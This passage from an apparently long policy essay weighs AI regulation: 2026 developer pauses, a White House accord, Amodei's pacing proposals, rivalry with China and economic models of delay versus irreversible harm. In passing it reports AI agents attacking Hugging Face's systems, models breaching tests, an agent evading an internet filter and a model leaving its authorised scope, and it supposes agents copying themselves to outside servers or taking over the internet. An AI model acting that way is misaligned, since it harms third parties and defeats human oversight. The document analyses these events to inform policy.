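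The same code seems to have worked better against accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. By analogy, AI developers can probably be trusted more to prevent failures that would hurt them than to prevent harms that spread among other people.

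Companies can also withdraw a promise when keeping it would put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that in February 2026 the company removed that commitment and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the racing model predicts, because the leader in that model can take only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic changed the policy openly, which is better than quietly ignoring it, but it did so before anyone could see whether it would keep the promise under pressure.

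California's SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework binding by letting the state seek a fine if the developer breaks it. But the threat of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps its own separate safety policy.

### The pauses of 2026

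In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times, though no law required it. Details of the August and September measures come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Measure | What came before it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until August 28 |
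| Anthropic paused riskier training and outside cyber tests, August | Breaches by its models during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI halted other training and tool use for its most capable models, September | An agent evaded an internet filter | OpenAI set no date, and said it would resume once it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | AISI has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |
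| Anthropic delayed training its next model, November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

These measures count against the simplest version of the racing argument, in which no competitor ever stops. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI also withheld a finished product because of its own test results, as advocates of pre-release safeguards want developers to do.

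But most of the pauses followed a failure the company had already noticed. They show that developers respond to near misses, but reveal much less about how carefully developers look for harms that have not yet happened. The pauses also came while Congress was considering several AI bills and federal officials were investigating the industry, so nobody knows how the companies would have behaved if they had been sure no law was coming.

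The pauses did not stop new releases for long. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing leading models after September, and that Anthropic released two in November, the month it announced the delay. Anthropic has since suspended general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. It might have released them anyway, but there is no sign that its rivals' restraint slowed it down.

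Investors did not react badly to the delay either. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, writes in *AI* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading in a company listed for less than two weeks is weak evidence, but it fits Amodei's view that caution can bring commercial rewards.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board would receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

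Doing all this well might have helped at OpenAI in June, when staff misjudged an alert and let a test continue. Someone outside the team running the test would have been responsible for checking whether the response was adequate.

The accord sets no penalties and gives no one the power to make a company comply. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or single method of testing, so each company can choose an auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The companies do not have to publish the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Federal Trade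 Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses.

The accord's signatories concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A statute would solve the enforcement problem but still leave each developer free to go as fast as it liked. Gan therefore expects the accord to reduce risk only by making developers more careful, and expects them to offset part of that reduction by speeding up. However, the model does not measure how well audits work, and an audit that stopped a dangerous test could do more good than a larger safety budget.

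### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Seventeen days before the signing, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

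His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

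OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. So the part of the plan that spread quickly takes a developer little time. Even that part has proved difficult, because companies have trade secrets to protect, and thezvi reports that evaluators have not received the full access that an employee has.

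Developers that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors to restrict output. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support. Congress could give developers a narrow exemption for agreements on safety and pace, which would remove a restriction on them but might reduce risk. The exemption would have to exclude agreements on prices.

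Some critics think the proposal is a way to avoid regulation. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, welcomed the call to slow down but suspected it was an effort to get ahead of government rules as pressure for them grew. She objected to an industry-run body deciding how much risk society should accept. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions a more cynical interpretation, that the essay was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

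The charge of avoiding regulation has been harder to sustain since Amodei published Part 2 on November 30. In it, he asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. He also wanted a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build the next one. Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day waiting period. The essay says federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can exceed, and should not weaken liability. Several months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had argued that transparency laws were not enough.

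A company can ask for strict laws out of self-interest. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected, as Thierer did, that costly rules protect established companies. He also objected that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who could halt an AI system. The cost objection applies more to audits and embedded evaluators than to the waiting period, which covers only models that advance the frontier and would therefore give followers time to catch up. However, delaying all the leaders equally would also keep them in their present order, which benefits the company in front.

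Others think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build such systems first.

### Rivalry with China

The same worry leads others to reject domestic rules altogether. Vice President JD Vance warned in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Opponents of domestic rules can accept that a rule would make American developers safer and still conclude that it raises the overall risk, because it might let a less careful Chinese developer build advanced AI first.

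An invented example shows when this would be true. Suppose that the first developer to reach some very powerful system determines how dangerous it is. An American developer without rules has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, an American developer under rules has a 6% chance, and a Chinese developer has a 20% chance. If *q* is the chance that the rules hand the lead to China, the overall risk with rules is

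6% × (1 − *q*) + 20% × *q*.

This is more than 10% only if *q* is above about 29%. A rule that causes a delay of a few days would be very unlikely to have that effect, but one that causes a delay of a year might.

The length of the American lead therefore matters, and Amodei puts it at rarely more than six to 12 months. A typical 75-day delay for each new model could use up a six-month lead by the third model if American developers lost all of that time and China lost none. They would lose less in practice, because the waiting period restricts what the new model may do and human researchers could keep working. SB 53 sets no waiting period.

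Abiri replies that such leads are too brief to justify giving up safety. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals can catch up that fast, the lead gained by abandoning a rule will soon disappear, while the danger from weaker safeguards remains. But a short lead can also support the opposite conclusion, because even a small delay can erase it. Abiri's reply is strongest if being first for a few months brings no lasting power, but those months might be enough to make the lead permanent if AI can rapidly improve its own successors.

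Abiri's other reply is that the two countries share many of the dangers. A pathogen or self-spreading cyberattack that began with an American model would cross borders, and China's being behind would not protect Americans from their own developers' mistakes. In the invented example, only the first developer could cause a disaster. If the second could cause one too, neither slowing nor rushing American developers would remove the risk from Chinese developers.

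The claim that Chinese developers are less careful also needs evidence. An opinion article in the Observer notes that China already requires some generative AI services to pass security assessments, which the United States does not. Those assessments focus heavily on political content and social stability, so passing one may show little about whether an agent would attack other companies' computers. Several leading Chinese developers also release open-weight models, so if they overtook their American competitors, nobody could recall the world's most capable models.

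Some rules can protect American developers' lead, even though rules can also shorten it. A rival that steals a model's parameters saves months of work and billions of dollars in computing, and companies' disclosures about their voluntary commitments were weakest on protecting parameters. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to strengthen that protection. A legal duty to secure parameters might therefore slow American developers slightly and Chinese developers more. Export controls on chips could also preserve some of the lead while safety rules apply at home, and Amodei wants both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also favours stronger measures against copying frontier models' capabilities.

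An agreement with China would make much of the argument unnecessary, because both countries' developers would slow down together. So far the two governments have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. According to Alberto, China's official response to Amodei's September essay called his proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip restrictions makes that suspicion easier to understand. Each government would also need a way to check that the other was not training a large model in secret, since a developer that broke the agreement unnoticed would gain the lead that the agreement was meant to prevent.

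## How to weigh delay against harm that cannot be undone

A government that could slow AI developers down would still have to decide how much delay a given danger justifies. Suppose that a new technology, if it is safe, brings benefits worth 10 a year for two years. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it brings no benefit and causes an irreversible loss of 100. Releasing it at once is worth

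0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

Now suppose that a year of research would show whether the technology is dangerous. If the government waits and then allows only a safe technology, it gives up the first year's benefit but avoids the loss. Waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 = 9.

Waiting has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a decision open, because nobody can undo the loss and the government will know more in a year. Immediate release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because 8 is more than zero, but that test omits option value because it compares releasing the technology now only with never releasing it.

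The answer changes with the size of the loss and with how people learn about the danger:

| Choice | Loss of 100 | Loss held to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 8 | 15 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | 9 | 9 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | −1 | 6 |
| Try it at one-tenth scale for a year, then decide | 8.9 | 9.6 |

If society can limit the loss to 30, immediate release is clearly best. If people can discover the danger only by using the technology, waiting loses its advantage, because the government faces the same risk a year later for half the benefit. In that case, a trial at one-tenth scale does almost as well as a year of perfect research would. The trial brings a benefit of 1 in the first year and 10 in the second if the technology is safe, and causes a loss of 10 if it is dangerous, so its expected value is 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9.

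### The break-even probability

Let *b* be one year's benefit, *L* the loss and *p* the chance of danger. Immediate release is worth (1 − *p*) × 2*b* − *pL*, and waiting for the truth is worth (1 − *p*) × *b*. The two are equal when (1 − *p*) × *b* = *pL*, which gives

*p* = *b* / (*b* + *L*).

The break-even probability is 9.1% for a loss of 100 and 25% for a loss of 30. The example's 10% is just above 9.1%, so waiting is only slightly better.

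The formula includes only the benefit that society gives up during the delay. The break-even probability for a one-year delay would be the same even if the technology stayed useful for 50 years, because the other 49 years of benefits arrive either way. The promise of enormous long-run benefits from AI is therefore a weak argument against a short delay, though a strong one against a ban.

The benefit of waiting also depends on how many of the dangerous technologies the year of research identifies. The government would release any that it missed. Each 10% missed would add 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 to the expected harm, so waiting is better than immediate release only if the research identifies more than 90% of them.

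The trial must be equally revealing, and the loss must shrink with the scale of use. A smaller loss is plausible for an office assistant that gives bad advice, but an AI agent that copies itself to outside servers might do all the damage from a single machine. If the trial could cause the whole loss of 100, it would be worth −0.1, and the government would do better to abandon the technology.

### What time teaches and what use teaches

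Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster that would damage every sector using it, and some of those sectors could not switch back.

Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that none is coming. In one paper's numerical example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance has fallen to 8.4%, and after 40 years to 3.3%. A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output from using it this year exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance that disaster strikes this year, times the chance that the sector is then stuck with the technology,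 times the damage from being stuck.

The resulting pace of adoption is very slow. Suppose the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, half of the sectors that adopt the new one could not switch back, and damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The formula implies that about 3% of sectors should have adopted the new technology after 20 years and 29% after 30, with full adoption after about 40. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

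Where the damage from a technology would exceed what it produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more capable technology would do more damage, and faster improvement puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so an early delay gives up relatively little of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

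Companies that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too early. A tax equal to the expected damage they ignore would correct this, but the right tax differs by sector. A single tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, and that order may be wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy yet profitable for social media platforms. They suggest letting low-damage sectors use the technology freely while the others wait until a set date. For example, a government could allow AI in office software without restriction but restrict it in power grids.

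In this model, society learns at the same rate no matter how many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows how much the results depend on this assumption. In his own two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology, so a harm cannot be discovered if nobody uses it.

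Suppose that full adoption brings benefits of 10 a year, and that a harmful technology also does damage of 30 a year. A government that puts the chance of harm at 40% expects to lose 2 in the first year (10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2). But full adoption will reveal whether the technology is harmful. If people can reverse adoption, they can stop using a harmful technology after the first year, and there is a 60% chance that the technology is safe and brings another 10 in the second. The expected total is 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4, so the government should go ahead at full scale even though it expects a loss in the first year.

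When adoption cannot be reversed, the chance to learn from use favours partial adoption in Gans's model. With a 30% chance of harm, a government that expected to learn nothing would adopt fully, because it expects to gain 1 a year. If it can learn from use, the best first-year level falls to about 58%, because a smaller commitment does less damage if the technology proves harmful. With a 35% chance of harm, a government that expected to learn nothing would not adopt at all. If it can learn from use, the best level rises to about 46%, because adoption is the only way to find out whether the technology is harmful. So in this model, learning from use always favours speed only if people can reverse adoption.

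In the newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended running small experiments while the damage can still be limited, instead of pausing. But small experiments can be uninformative. By his own formula, if a trial at one-tenth scale has only a 10% chance of revealing the danger, its value in the opening example drops from 8.9 to 0.8. Small trials are most useful for failures that are common or easy to notice.

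Gans thinks lab learning suits products that behave the same way inside and outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well when a product's effects depend on how people respond, as with a chatbot that changes how students study. AI developers need to learn both in the laboratory and from real-world use, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that even laboratory learning is not always safe.

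### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. Scaling up risks spreading something dangerous, while waiting postpones the benefits. Some dangers appear only after long, widespread use, so a large, short trial and a small, long one could both miss them.

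The company may know more than the regulator, but it is also more willing to take risks because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. The regulator therefore sets an adaptive speed limit. In each period, it works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given the evidence so far, and forbids the company to go further. Below the limit, the company can do as it likes and pays no tax. In the opening example, if the danger can be discovered only through use, the regulator could allow one-tenth scale in the first year, then raise the limit if the trial goes well or leave it unchanged if it goes badly.

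The two economists prove that the speed limit is robust, meaning that it has the best worst case for society of any rule. To compare rules, the regulator considers every way the company might learn and every set of preferences the model allows it, then finds the case in which society does worst under each rule. Under the speed limit, if the company knows no more than the regulator, society does at least as well as if the regulator controlled the technology directly. If the company knows more and holds back, it does so because it has learned something worrying or wants to wait for more evidence, and society benefits from its caution.

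A robust rule in this sense may not be the best on average, and its worst case may still be bad. If the regulator's evidence is poor, the rule guarantees little. Another assumption of the model is that the company loses something when the technology is dangerous. A company that profited from harm, like the platforms in the disinformation example, would have no reason to stop short of the limit, and society would gain nothing from the company's private knowledge.

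The limit has a practical advantage over a fixed pause because it changes as evidence arrives. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the limit is also the only robust rule that the regulator would never have reason to replace, so a company cannot profit by waiting for the regulator to abandon it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, in hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and developers had learned a lot by scaling up. They wrote in June 2026, a month before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. An adaptive limit could have allowed most of the scaling since 2023 and tightened after the attack. It would have needed to cover developers' internal use as well as public release.

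### Risking extinction for faster growth

The opening example measured benefits and losses in the same units, which is difficult when the loss is everyone's life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compared the two using what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. By that measure, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's annual consumption.

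Suppose that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption, the risk is equivalent to losing 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so they should accept the risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop immediately. Even at 1%, they should stop eventually, because people value a year of life more relative to consumption as they grow richer. Once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, the loss reaches 10% and another year of AI is no longer worth the risk.

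How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Years of AI growth | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly: each doubling adds the same well-being | 40 | About 55-fold | 33% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In the two more cautious cases, the well-being that consumption can provide has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk of extinction. But Jones found that people might rationally accept much larger risks if AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives, because extra years of life do not lose value in the way that extra possessions do.

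Jones made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% to show how the trade-off works. In the first case, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Although his model doesn't include learning, the size of that change suggests that research into the true risk could be very valuable, even if it took several years.

People would also disagree about the right policy. Jones points out that people with low incomes have more to gain from growth and would accept a larger risk than people who are already comfortable. A single average does not show this disagreement, and no individual can opt out of a risk of extinction.

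### When standing still is dangerous

Waiting looks less attractive if the world is unsafe in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study this case in *Existential Risk and Growth*. According to Gan's summary in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), they found that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk when stagnation is not safe.

Developing a risky technology faster can lower the total risk by shortening the time people live with existing dangers. Suppose that existing dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until a new technology removes them. Developing the technology carries a one-time 5% risk, however long it takes. The total risk is about 14% if development takes ten years and about 10% if it takes five.

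But haste could make development more dangerous. In this example, the faster path is no longer safer if the single risk rises from 5% to more than about 9.7%. The argument for speed is therefore strongest when the old danger is large, the new technology would remove it, and the new danger does not depend on how quickly developers work.

Existing AI models stay in use during a pause in developing new ones. Each month of use brings more chances for something to go wrong, so some risk builds up even if the models don't become more capable. A pause is useful mainly if developers use it to make existing and future models safer.

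### Promising safety and speed together

Some proposals for slowing AI are meant both to limit the danger and to prevent long delays. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines when a government can do both. A risk ceiling caps the chance of catastrophe in any month. Deadlines set how late the developer may reach each level of capability, so that a rival does not overtake it.

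Whether a policy can meet both the danger ceiling and the deadline depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's scenario starts when AI can automate software engineering and lasts 18 months at full speed. Allowing 12 months of delay sets the deadline at 30 months. Without any safety research, the most capable model would by the end be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would need to halve the danger 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the developer's computing power, the research takes about 17 months, which leaves time for development. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both.

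Gan proposes that the developer spend a year only on safety research and then follow its original development path. He assumes that the developer's computing power quadruples in that time, so the developer can then follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This policy meets both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in his full-speed scenario.

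Customers would get no AI services from the developer for 30 months, and it would be hard to persuade any company to accept that. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and customers would lose about 4% of the value of five years' services.

In his other paper, Gan finds that a developer can also reduce risk without delaying new capabilities, by moving computing power from customers to safety research. The developer does most of this early so that the knowledge protects every later model. In his main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose about two months' worth of services. If the chance at full speed is only 25%, it falls to 14%. So a government does not always have to choose between safety and speed.

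These percentages are derived from a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% and the assumed productivity both come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

That gap affects the choice of rule. A risk ceiling caps the danger but lets the delay grow if research goes badly. A rule that reserves a fixed share of computing power for safety lets the developer keep to its timetable, but the danger may turn out higher than expected. A government that fears catastrophe more than losing its lead would prefer the ceiling.

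### Assumptions that favour lighter or stricter rules

The economists reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about the technology. These are the assumptions that matter most:

| Question | Favours lighter rules | Favours stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Can people reverse adoption or limit the damage? | Yes, quickly and cheaply | No |
| What reveals the danger? | Mostly use | Mostly research and time |
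| How does the possible damage grow? | It stays below the benefits | It grows with capability and exceeds them |
| Who bears the damage? | Mostly the company | Mostly other people |
| What are the main benefits? | Longer and healthier lives | More consumption for people who are already well off |
| How safe is standing still? | Existing dangers are large, and AI would reduce them | Existing dangers are small, or AI would not reduce them |

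There can be reasons both to release an AI product early and to wait. For example, use may be the best way to find an open-weight model's faults, but nobody can reverse its release. In Gans's model, that combination supports limited adoption. A developer could limit adoption by first offering the model through its own servers and deciding later whether to publish the weights.

Advance restrictions may not be the best remedy even where companies bear too little of the damage. In another paper, Gans found that liability and other measures applied after a harm appears outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. This finding is less reassuring for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the developer can pay.

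Low productivity in safety research can be a reason for a longer delay or a shorter one, depending on how a government makes the decision. A government that insists on a risk ceiling must accept a longer delay, while one that weighs costs against benefits might decide that delay is not worth much because researchers would achieve little with the extra time.

### Regulators who err, are captured or cannot enforce

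All these models describe a government that tries to do what is best for society and can make developers obey. In the opening example, waiting was worth only 1 more than immediate release, so small mistakes by the regulator could cancel the gain. Suppose that after the year of research, the regulator wrongly approves 5% of dangerous technologies and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. Waiting is then worth

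0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 10 = 8.05,

which is hardly better than 8. A larger possible loss makes the case for waiting much less sensitive to such mistakes. With a loss of 1,000, immediate release is worth −82, while waiting with the same error rates is still worth 3.55. Imperfect regulators are therefore a good reason to leave moderate risks alone, and a much weaker reason to ignore catastrophic ones.

A temporary rule may also become permanent. In the two-year example, waiting is no longer worthwhile if the chance that the government never lifts the restriction is more than one in nine. For a technology that would stay useful for 50 years, a chance of about one in 440 is enough to rule out waiting. Long-run benefits do not affect the case for a short delay, but they matter a great deal if the delay might never end. An automatic expiry date would reduce the risk that the rule becomes permanent.

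Delaying rules can also close off options. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing advanced AI, recommends that governments worried about acting too early or too late start now to build the capacity to regulate. Hiring people who can evaluate models costs much less than a pause, and their skills are useful whether a government later tightens or relaxes the rules.

Regulators would also need a lot of information to apply these models. Acemoglu and Lensman's policy requires them to know which sectors face the greatest damage. Gan's risk ceiling requires outside assessors to estimate a monthly chance of catastrophe that nobody can observe directly. A developer would have strong reasons to argue for a low estimate, and the assessors might depend on that developer for access and future work.

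Regulatory capture would undermine even a well-designed speed limit. A regulator that served one company could set the limit too high to affect that company, or set a lower one for its competitors. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them. Their proof that the regulator would have no reason to abandon the rule assumes that the regulator still wants what is best for society.

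Enforcement matters most when some developers are beyond the regulator's reach. If the government makes its own developers wait a year and a developer abroad releases the same technology immediately, the wait doesn't protect anyone from the foreign version. As in the argument about China, the rule makes things worse only if it lets a less careful developer release the technology first.
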